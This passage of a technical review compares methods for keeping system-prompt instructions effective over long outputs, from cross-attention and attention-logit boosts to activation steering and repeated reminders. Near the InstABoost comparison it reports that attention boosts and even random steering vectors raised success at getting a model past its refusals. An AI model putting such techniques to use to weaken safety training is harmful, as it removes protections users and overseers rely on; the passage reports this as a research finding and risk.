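The sentiment scores come from a parallel test in which the code was an average of phrases such as "That's awesome". In both tests, the code had almost no effect until the researchers increased the attention on it, even though it was available through cross-attention at every step. Much of this is probably because the model was not trained with such codes, so the result is weaker evidence about a module like the Residual Memory Transformer, which learns to use its instruction.

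Extra attention also could not produce behaviour the model had hardly learned. With a code for questions that offer a choice, such as "Or would you go there instead?", their rate stayed at or near zero. Hazarika and colleagues note that these questions were rare in the training data.

Strengthening the control signal helped only up to a point. When the researchers multiplied the attention on the relevant fact by 5, human raters found the replies more informative, with no significant loss of fluency or relevance. A factor of 50 made the replies repeat even more of the fact, but perplexity on common topics rose from 9.66 to 12.23. The study limited replies to 40 tokens, so it tested the strength of the control signal but not how long it lasted.

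### CoCon's joint softmax

A model can encode the control signal separately and still make it compete with the text. Chan, Ong and colleagues (2020), in *CoCon*, inserted a control block into GPT-2 Medium after its seventh layer. The first seven layers encode the control text, which can be any phrase or passage whose content the output should reflect. The new block combines its keys with those of the text:

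$$K'=[K^{(c)};K],\qquad V'=[V^{(c)};V],\qquad \text{output}=\mathrm{softmax}(QK'^\top)\,V'$$

$K^{(c)}$ and $V^{(c)}$ are the keys and values of the control text, and $K$ and $V$ are those of the text so far. CoCon uses a single softmax over the control text and the text so far, so it is subject to attention dilution.

Chan and colleagues include an optional number, $\tau_{\text{content}}$, that raises or lowers the logits of all the control tokens. A fixed value would only delay the dilution, so a user would have to raise it as the text grew to keep the control text's share constant.

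CoCon may still resist fading better than expected from its joint softmax. The block modifies the states from the last token of the opening onward, and these states pass into the remaining layers, where later tokens can attend to them. The control text can therefore continue to influence later tokens indirectly, through these states.

### Gated cross-attention in vision-language models

Cross-attention has steered frozen language models on a larger scale in systems that answer questions about images. *Flamingo* (2022) describes a model with cross-attention blocks between the layers of a frozen language model. As *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains, training changes the new blocks but leaves the language model's own layers as they were. Each block changes the text's hidden state *h* roughly as follows, before a second gated step with a feed-forward network:

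$$h' = h+\tanh(\alpha)\,\text{CrossAttn}(h,\text{image})$$

The gate α is a single learned number that starts at zero, like the gate in LLaMA-Adapter, so the images have no effect at first. During training, the gates in all layers of a 3-billion-parameter version quickly moved away from zero. This suggests that the model uses the image throughout its layers, but *Flamingo* warns against strong conclusions, because the values that the gate multiplies may also vary in size from layer to layer.

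Once training ends, the gate has the same value for every token, so it does not close as the text grows. It also cannot open for a word that depends on the image and close for a word like "and". The attention itself has to make any such adjustment, for example through control values that nearly cancel out.

In a document with several images, Flamingo also restricts each token to attending only to the most recent image before it. An earlier image can then affect the text only through the hidden states of tokens that attended to it, or through the words those states led the model to write. If a control module worked this way, a new instruction would fully replace the old one in the cross-attention layers, but later tokens could no longer attend directly to a standing rule once another instruction arrived. To keep both available, the module would have to encode them together, and they would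 then compete for attention in the same softmax.

An image is also an easier case than many instructions. A caption has to refer to the image almost immediately, so training frequently reinforces keeping the gates open. A rule to ask before deleting emails may not apply until hundreds of tokens later, so a module would need training examples with equally long gaps.

### Encoder-decoder models on longer texts

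Recent comparisons of encoder-decoder and decoder-only models cover much longer texts, though they do not test control. In *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of model at sizes from about 150 million to 8 billion parameters. They trained their encoder-decoder, RedLLM, to encode the first 1,024 tokens of a sequence and predict the next 1,024. The decoder-only models trained on the same 2,048-token sequences.

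The researchers then looked at RedLLM's attention as it processed eight documents, each with 512 input tokens and 7,680 target tokens. The target tokens attended to much the same subset of input tokens from the beginning of the target to the end. RedLLM uses rotary encoding in its cross-attention and continues the position numbers from the input into the target, so distance could have altered this pattern, but on average it apparently did not.

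This is the longest direct observation of stable cross-attention among these studies. It is consistent with the view that a control signal could remain accessible for thousands of tokens. But attention sinks would look equally stable, and a head that always attends to the same tokens may give little weight to relevant ones. The researchers averaged the weights over all heads and layers, which could hide changes in individual heads. They also supplied the target text instead of having the model generate it.

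RedLLM's perplexity also rose more gradually on long texts. The decoder-only models were stable up to about 4,096 tokens, after which their perplexity rose sharply. Below that length, they often did better than RedLLM.

Lasting access to the input through cross-attention may not explain why RedLLM's predictions stay stable. Its perplexity rose in much the same way with 512 input tokens as with 1,024. Even with a single input token, the main difference was poorer performance on short sequences. If access to a rich input kept the predictions stable, removing nearly all of that input should have had a larger effect.

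The decoder's self-attention is another possible explanation. In both kinds of model, tokens at later positions attended less to their immediate neighbours, but the decline was greater in the decoder-only models. RedLLM also had an extra normalisation step after attention. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues say that the cause of RedLLM's behaviour on long texts remains unclear.

After instruction tuning, RedLLM performed about as well as the decoder-only models or better. But when the researchers let the decoder-only models attend to the input in both directions, those models did better than RedLLM on tasks given without examples. Fu and colleagues' translation results also suggest that part of the benefit attributed to an encoder-decoder comes from two-way attention within the input, which a decoder-only model can have too.

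T5Gemma 2 is further evidence that not every advantage of an encoder-decoder comes from the separate softmax. Its decoder merges self-attention and cross-attention under a joint softmax, yet before instruction tuning it outperformed the decoder-only Gemma 3 on tests with long inputs. On RULER, which tests retrieval and related skills, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 51.7 with inputs of 128,000 tokens, while the T5Gemma 2 model whose encoder and decoder are each about that size scored 57.6. After instruction tuning, Gemma 3 scored higher on this test, 46.9 to 39.5, but T5Gemma 2 still had the higher average across the four long-input scores.

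T5Gemma 2 has nearly twice as many parameters in its layers, and the two models had different instruction tuning, so this is not a controlled comparison of architectures. Long-input tests also don't measure lasting control. In these tests, the model has to find information in a long document but usually writes only a short answer, whereas lasting control requires it to follow a short instruction throughout a long output.

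An ablation by Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues for T5Gemma 2 suggests that frequent access to the input may matter more than a separate softmax. They started from an earlier model with separate cross-attention in every decoder layer. Average benchmark performance fell by 1.3 points when they kept cross-attention in only one of every six layers, but by only 0.3 points when they merged it with self-attention. These were general benchmarks, so the drops could be different for control over a long text.

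T5Gemma 2's design may also limit dilution without a separate softmax. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, every decoder layer attends to all of the encoder's final states, but five out of six layers use a sliding window, which restricts attention to nearby tokens. If the window restricts only the decoder's own tokens, as this description suggests, the number of tokens sharing attention with the instruction in those layers stops growing once the text fills the window. With a 1,000-token window and evenly spread attention, a 20-token instruction would keep about 2% of the attention however long the text became. In the remaining layers, its share would keep falling as the text grew.

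## Can the fading be corrected without a separate encoder?

A prompt can get more attention without an added encoder. Several research groups have strengthened instructions by changing a model's attention logits while it runs. Other methods change the hidden states or the final predictions, or repeat the instruction.

### A boost that grows with the text

Yang and colleagues designed LaPA² to counter attention dilution. At every step, in every layer and head, it adds the same amount to the logit of each prefix token:

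$$\alpha \ln\frac{l}{p}$$

Here *p* is the number of prefix tokens, *l* is the total length and α sets the strength. The boost multiplies each prefix token's weight by $(l/p)^{\alpha}$. If all logits were otherwise equal, the prefix's share of attention would be

$$\text{share}=\frac{(l/p)^{\alpha}\,p}{(l/p)^{\alpha}\,p+l-p}$$

With α = 1/2, a 20-token prefix in a text of 512 tokens gets a boost of 1.6, which multiplies its weight by about 5. Its share rises from 3.9% to 17%.

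| Total length | No boost | α = 1/2 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 31% | 45% | 59% | 82% |
| 512 tokens | 3.9% | 17% | 51% | 96% |
| 8,192 tokens | 0.24% | 4.7% | 50% | 99.8% |

When α is below 1, the prefix's share of attention still falls, but more slowly. At α = 1 it settles at one half, and above 1 the prefix eventually takes almost all the attention. In real heads, the prefix can dominate even at α = 1. If a head already gives each prefix token ten times the weight of an ordinary token, the prefix's share approaches 91%, which leaves little for the text.

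### What LaPA² gained and what it cost

Yang and colleagues set α to 1/2 for the three methods on GPT-2 Medium. The table shows accuracy (in percent) and perplexity at 512 tokens, without and with LaPA².

| Method | Sentiment accuracy | Sentiment perplexity | Topic accuracy | Topic perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air-Decoding | 89.07 → 94.27 | 21.74 → 33.67 | 81.18 → 84.08 | 22.69 → 32.54 |
| Contrastive Prefixes | 79.07 → 82.67 | 21.92 → 32.16 | 69.15 → 73.85 | 22.76 → 33.44 |
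| Prefix alone | 64.60 → 73.27 | 23.65 → 35.66 | 70.33 → 72.15 | 12.51 → 9.23 |

Accuracy rose in all six cases. Perplexity rose by about half in five of them. In the sixth it fell, probably because the text became more repetitive, with the proportion of distinct three-token sequences dropping from 56% to 37%.

The higher perplexity may overstate the loss of fluency. Three people used a five-point scale to rate 100 texts for each of two combinations of method and task. LaPA² improved the match with the requested attribute by 0.22 points in one combination and 0.24 in the other, while fluency stayed about the same.

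LaPA² slowed the decline in accuracy with length but did not stop it. Between 64 and 512 tokens, Air-Decoding's sentiment accuracy fell by 3.4 points with LaPA² and 7.0 without, and its topic accuracy fell by 12.4 points with LaPA² and 15.1 without. With α = 1/2, the prefix's share of attention still shrinks, which could explain part of the remaining decline. The rest may be unrelated to attention to the prefix.

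Air-Decoding's improvement also came only partly from the prefix. For this method, LaPA² includes a second boost, applied when the model makes its ordinary prediction without a prefix. It strengthens the opening words that the model has to continue, such as "Once upon a time". Yang and colleagues tested the two boosts at 256 tokens:

| Air-Decoding, 256 tokens | Sentiment accuracy | Sentiment perplexity | Topic accuracy |
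|---|---|---|---|
| No boost | 94.00% | 22.26 | 87.00% |
| Prefix boost | 95.40% | 21.91 | 87.43% |
| Prefix and opening boosts | 98.07% | 33.89 | 89.13% |

Most of the gain and all of the extra perplexity appeared only with the second boost, which does not strengthen the control signal. When the openings were toxic, the second boost also made Air-Decoding's output more toxic, raising its toxicity score from 23.14 to 26.08.

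The prefix-only method gives cleaner evidence. Boosting the prefix raised sentiment accuracy from 68.13% to 76.87% at 256 tokens, but it also increased perplexity from 25.14 to 36.80. Adding the second boost lowered accuracy slightly.

The trade-off was worse in a larger model. With the prefix "Very nontoxic:" and α = 1, LLaMA-2 7B's toxicity at 512 tokens fell from 37.55 to 35.82, but its perplexity rose from 12.77 to 32.56. Yang and colleagues leave texts longer than 2,000 tokens to future work and note that LaPA² would need changes for conversations with instructions in several places.

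### Split-softmax

Li and colleagues make their correction after the softmax. If the system prompt has a share π of a head's attention, split-softmax changes that share to

$$\pi' = \pi^{k}, \qquad 0\le k\le 1$$

and scales down the attention on everything else so that the total is still one. With *k* = 1/2, a share of 4% becomes 20% and a share of 1% becomes 10%. If the original share halves when the text doubles in length, the new share falls by only about 30%. This is close to the effect of LaPA² with α = 1/2 in long texts.

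LaPA² multiplies the prefix's weight by the same factor in every head, while split-softmax uses a larger factor in heads where the prompt's share of attention is smaller. With *k* = 1/2, a share of 0.01% grows a hundredfold to 1%, while a share of 25% only doubles. A low share may be appropriate in some heads, such as those that attend to the previous token.

Li and colleagues tested split-softmax on LLaMA2-chat-70B in eight-round conversations with 20 pairs of system prompts. They compared split-softmax with repeating the system prompt and with a method that contrasts predictions made with and without the prompt. To detect side effects, they also asked questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, partway through the conversations.

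All three methods lowered MMLU accuracy as their strength increased. For the same loss of accuracy, split-softmax kept the model following its prompt at least as well as the other two. But it outperformed repetition mainly in the early rounds and did worse in the later ones, which is disappointing for a method meant to stop the prompt's influence from fading with distance.

### Does the boost need to grow?

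If dilution is the main problem, a boost that grows with the text should work better than a constant one. Xiang compared the two on small Qwen2.5 chat models with the system prompt "answer only in French". The growing boost had the same form as in LaPA², and the constant boost had the same average strength as the growing one.

In the first test, each model wrote 2,048 tokens in one go. A growing boost with α = 1/2 raised the proportion of texts entirely in French from 31% to 94% in the 0.5-billion-parameter model. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, boosting raised the proportion from 84% to between 94% and 100%, depending on the boost. A constant boost did as well as a growing one in this larger model.

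In the second test, the larger model wrote a story over eight turns while the user asked in English for each new chapter. Xiang ran 32 conversations for each setting.

| Boost | Conversations entirely in French | French share of the last three turns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 0.81–0.87 (all turns after the first) |
| Growing, α = 0.1 | 84% | 0.90 |
| Constant, same average | 84% | 0.94 |
| Growing, α = 0.25 | 91% | 0.96 |
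| Constant, same average | 88% | 0.94 |

The difference between 91% and 88% is one conversation, and the rise from 78% to 91% is only four. Xiang describes the improvements as trends and concludes that the extra attention helped, regardless of the shape of the boost.

These tests were unlikely to show an advantage for the growing boost, because the two boosts are too similar over such lengths. With α = 0.25, the growing boost multiplies a prompt token's weight by only 1.8 as the context grows from 200 to 2,000 tokens. From 200 to 200,000 tokens, the factor would be 5.6, so a growing boost could still work better in much longer conversations.

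Yang and colleagues also compared a constant boost with a growing one at 256 tokens. With the prefix alone, the constant boost gave higher sentiment accuracy (79.13% against 76.87%) but higher perplexity (41.58 against 36.80). With Air-Decoding, the growing boost was better on both measures. The constant boost was slightly stronger on average, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of making the boost grow.

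Xiang also found that boosted models tended to write about the instruction itself. In the single-text test with the larger model, the share of texts that did this in their second half rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%. Much of this was filler, because the test forced the model to keep writing after the story had ended. The constant boost caused less of it.

In the conversations, where replies could end naturally, the effect was concentrated in the first reply and had disappeared by the later turns. In the first reply, the constant boost produced more leaked words than the growing boost, with 12.9 per 1,000 compared with 8.6 at the higher strength. A growing boost starts out weaker, which may reduce leakage in the first reply.

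In Pythia-160m, a moderate growing boost (α = 1/2) raised perplexity by only 2.6%, compared with 16% for the full-strength boost, but it also slowed the fading less. With the moderate boost, the prompt's trace in the deepest measured layer still shrank by 67% between 100 and 1,000 tokens, compared with 78% without a boost.

### Constant boosts and minimum shares

Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) present InstABoost in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*. The method multiplies the attention weight of every instruction token by the same constant in every layer and head. They tune this constant for each task, up to a maximum of 20. Like any fixed advantage in the logits, the boost delays dilution but does not stop it.

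Their theory treats the instruction and the rest of the context as sets of competing rules. If *m* instruction rules and *k* other rules apply at a given step, a boost of *B* makes the instruction harder to override by a factor of about

$$\frac{m\,e^{B}+k}{m+k}$$

With a multiplier of 10, the factor is 5.5 when one instruction rule competes with one other rule, but only 1.09 when it competes with 99. On this account, a constant boost offers less protection as competing material accumulates in the conversation.

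Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, propose SpotLight, which sets a minimum share instead. If the instruction's current share ψ is below a target, SpotLight adds ln(target/ψ) to its logits. The new share is then

$$\frac{\text{target}}{1+\text{target}-\psi}$$

With SpotLight's usual target of 10%, the boosted share is always between 9.1% and 10%, regardless of text length. A share of 0.24% at 8,192 tokens would get a boost of about 3.7. SpotLight therefore comes closer than the other boosts to the guarantee of a separate softmax. However, it imposes the minimum on every head, including those that serve other functions, while a cross-attention module adds new heads for this purpose.

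An older method, PASTA, reduces attention to everything except the instruction, but only in selected heads, which take many trial runs to find. Guardieiro and colleagues compared the three methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, along with activation steering, which changes the hidden states directly. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Method | Persona | Emotion | Getting past refusals | Question answering | Avoiding toxicity |
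|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 86.0 | 69.3 | 0.0 | 62.5 | 64.0 |
| InstABoost | 92.5 | 88.0 | 59.4 | 62.5 | 62.0 |
| SpotLight | 79.0 | 92.7 | 2.5 | 58.0 | 58.0 |
| PASTA | 88.5 | 82.3 | 0.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Activation steering (Linear) | 58.0 | 27.0 | 66.2 | 59.0 | 48.0 |
| Activation steering (DiffMean) | 1.5 | 52.7 | 0.6 | 57.5 | 21.0 |

Extra attention helped most with emotions and made little difference to question answering or toxicity, where the margins of error are 7 to 10 points. The refusals column also shows a risk, since the same boost can strengthen an instruction to ignore safety training. The table compares methods by task, so it does not show whether any of them slows fading.

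Venkateswaran and Contractor tested SpotLight on 300 five-turn conversations they had built, comparing accuracy at the start and end. On average, accuracy fell by 18.2% without SpotLight and by 9.3% with it. For Granite 3.1 8B, the fall shrank from 22.1% to 6.3%. SpotLight also raised accuracy on single prompts by 5 to 11 points in all seven models tested (3 to 72 billion parameters), so some of its benefit is unrelated to distance.

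The two groups disagree about SpotLight's side effects, but they used different strengths. At a target of 10%, Venkateswaran and Contractor found that an automated judge usually rated SpotLight's answers at least as good as the originals. Guardieiro and colleagues found that higher targets made answers less relevant. With a target of 40% and an instruction to sound sad, the model answered "How do you define art?" by describing its sadness, without mentioning art. With InstABoost, the model still answered the question at nearly the method's highest strength.

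SpotLight increased response times by 3% to 33%, depending on the model and task, compared with about 13% for the Residual Memory Transformer on GPT-2 Large. SpotLight also uses more memory because it has to inspect the attention weights, which rules out some common optimisations. Venkateswaran and Contractor acknowledge that their test responses were not particularly long.

### Sharper attention for all tokens

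*Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (Nakanishi, 2025) changes the softmax itself. Nakanishi first let a small model learn a separate scaling factor for the logits at each context length. The learned factors grew roughly with the logarithm of the length. Scalable-Softmax therefore multiplies every logit by *s* ln *n*, where *n* is the number of tokens and *s* is a learned number for each head. A token whose logit is more than 1/*s* above all others then keeps nearly all the attention, however long the text becomes.

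This helps a prompt only if its tokens already have higher logits than the rest. Suppose the logits of a 20-token prompt are 2.3 above those of all other tokens, and *s* is 0.168, the value Nakanishi used when adding the method to a trained model. At 8,192 tokens, the prompt would get 7.4% of the attention instead of 2.4%. If its logits were 2.3 below the others, its share would fall from 0.024% to 0.007%. LaPA² and SpotLight raise the prompt's share in both cases because they act specifically on the prompt's tokens.

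Nakanishi trained models with 162 million parameters on sequences of 1,024 tokens and tested them on sequences of 20,000. Those with Scalable-Softmax predicted text better at long lengths, up to about ten times the training length. The method worked best when used from the start of training. Introducing it for the last 25,000 of 200,000 training steps worked almost as well, but adding it after training hurt predictions in short contexts.

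Before the long-text tests, Nakanishi also changed a setting of the rotary encoding without retraining. This harmed the standard model even at short lengths, so the comparison may exaggerate the benefit of Scalable-Softmax. The tests measured prediction and the retrieval of facts, so they don't show whether a model keeps following an instruction as it writes. Under Xiang's analysis, prompt information should last longer with this method, because the growing logits break the theorem's assumption that logits are bounded.

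### Prefixes outside the joint softmax

Another correction is to give the prefix its own softmax, as LLaMA-Adapter does. The prefix then doesn't compete with the rest of the text for attention, which is the main protection cross-attention provides, and no encoder is needed. But the prefix is a fixed set of trained vectors, so a user cannot replace it with a new written instruction.

*PrefixMemory-Tuning* goes further and replaces the prefix with a trained module outside the attention head. The module approximates the prefix's effect without sharing a softmax with the text. The paper argues that ordinary prefix-tuning performs poorly on modern models because the prefix is "trapped" inside the head.

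In tests with only a few training examples per task, this design matched LoRA, a popular method that trains small changes to a model's weights. Earlier forms of prefix-tuning did much worse. This supports the idea that the joint softmax limits prefixes, but the tests measured how well a model learns a task, so the gain may not come from resistance to dilution. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* describes the design as a proof of concept.

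### Contrasting predictions with and without the prompt

Another approach leaves attention alone and exaggerates the prompt's effect on the output. The software runs the model twice for each token, once with the prompt and once without, and combines the two predictions:

$$\ln p' = \ln p_{\text{without}} + \lambda\,(\ln p_{\text{with}} - \ln p_{\text{without}})$$

It then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary prompting, and larger values strengthen the prompt's effect. Li and colleagues tested a version called classifier-free guidance. PREADD, one of the detoxification methods described earlier, uses the same idea.

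A fixed λ amplifies the prompt's effect but does not keep it from fading. Suppose the prompt makes "lovely" 7.4 times as likely relative to "awful" early in a text, but only 1.6 times as likely later. On a natural-log scale, its effect has fallen from 2 to 0.5. With λ = 1.5, the values become 3 and 0.75, still a fall of three-quarters. To compensate, λ would have to increase as the text gets longer.

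Li and colleagues' results fit this. Classifier-free guidance kept LLaMA2-chat-70B very close to its system prompt in the first round, but the benefit did not carry over well to later rounds. Guidance also roughly doubles the computation, but it needs only the next-token probabilities from each run, so it could work with a commercial model whose provider exposes all of them.

### Activation steering

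Activation steering adds a vector to the model's hidden states as it generates text. Researchers can find a vector for sadness, for example, by comparing the hidden states for sad and neutral texts. The same vector is then added at every token without passing through a softmax, so new text cannot dilute it directly.

The effect on behaviour was much less dependable. In tests by Guardieiro and colleagues, DiffMean raised success on emotions from 4.3% with no instruction to 52.7%, but a written instruction alone achieved 69.3%. For personas, DiffMean did worse than no intervention. On tasks designed to bypass refusals, a vector in a random direction had the highest success rate of any method, 82.5%. Disturbing the model was apparently enough to weaken its refusals, so success on those tasks is weak evidence of precise control.

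Stronger steering also damaged the text. When the model was asked to define art, steering with DiffMean at a strength of 0.4 produced a fluent, gloomy answer. At 0.6, the answer was repetitive and included the phrase "a sense of grief that is a sense of sorrow". Guardieiro and colleagues suggest that changing hidden states directly can push them outside the range they occupied in training, while changing attention only reweights information that is already there.

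Venkateswaran and Contractor add that activation steering needs pairs of contrasting examples for each instruction and that vectors for several instructions are hard to combine. A fixed vector may suit an instruction about tone, but a rule such as "ask before deleting any email" applies only at certain moments.

The best evidence about length comes from a related method, FreeCtrl. It kept its control over sentiment up to 512 tokens but became less accurate at controlling topic, so avoiding the softmax was not enough to prevent every decline.

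### Repeating the instruction

The simplest correction is to repeat the instruction, which brings it closer to the next reply and adds more copies to the context. The earlier example had a 50-token system prompt, 50-token user messages and 200-token replies, with attention spread evenly. Repeating the prompt before every user message would raise its share of attention after eight rounds from 2.4% to 17%, and the share would still be 17% at the end of each later round. The context would be about 20% longer.

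Reminders compare well with the more complicated methods. When Venkateswaran and Contractor repeated the instructions in every turn, accuracy over five turns fell by about 5%, compared with 20% when they appeared only at the start. Adding SpotLight improved results further. Restating the rule also prevented most violations in the inbox-cleaning tests described at the beginning.

A reminder requires no access to the model's weights or attention, so it works with any chatbot. Its main drawback is that repeated system prompts take up a substantial part of the context window, as Li and colleagues note. Repetition also lowered MMLU accuracy in their tests. A reminder is harder to use within a single long answer, because the software has to interrupt the model and insert text that the reader should not see.

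### Comparison of the methods

The last column gives the longest outputs or conversations in which researchers tested control. It leaves out tests of prediction and retrieval.

| Method | What it changes | Main cost | Access needed | Longest test of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaPA² | Prompt's share, with a growing boost | Perplexity often up by about half | Attention logits | 512 tokens |
| Xiang's boosts | Prompt's share, growing or constant | Talk about the instruction | Attention logits | 2,048 tokens; 8 turns |
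| Split-softmax | Prompt's share, most where it is lowest | Lower MMLU accuracy | Attention weights | 8 rounds |
| InstABoost | Prompt's share, with a constant boost | Slightly lower fluency and relevance | Attention logits | Not compared by length |
| SpotLight | Prompt's share, with a minimum | 3–33% more time; more memory | Attention logits | 5 turns |
| Scalable-Softmax | Sharpness of all attention | Works best if used throughout training | Model weights and training | None |
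| Prefix outside the joint softmax | Path from the prefix to the output | Training for each task | Model weights | None |
| Contrasting predictions | Output probabilities | Two runs per token | Next-token probabilities | 8 rounds |
| Activation steering | Hidden states | Repetitive text at high strength | Hidden states and examples | 512 tokens (FreeCtrl) |
| Reminders | Position and number of copies | Context space | None | 8 rounds |
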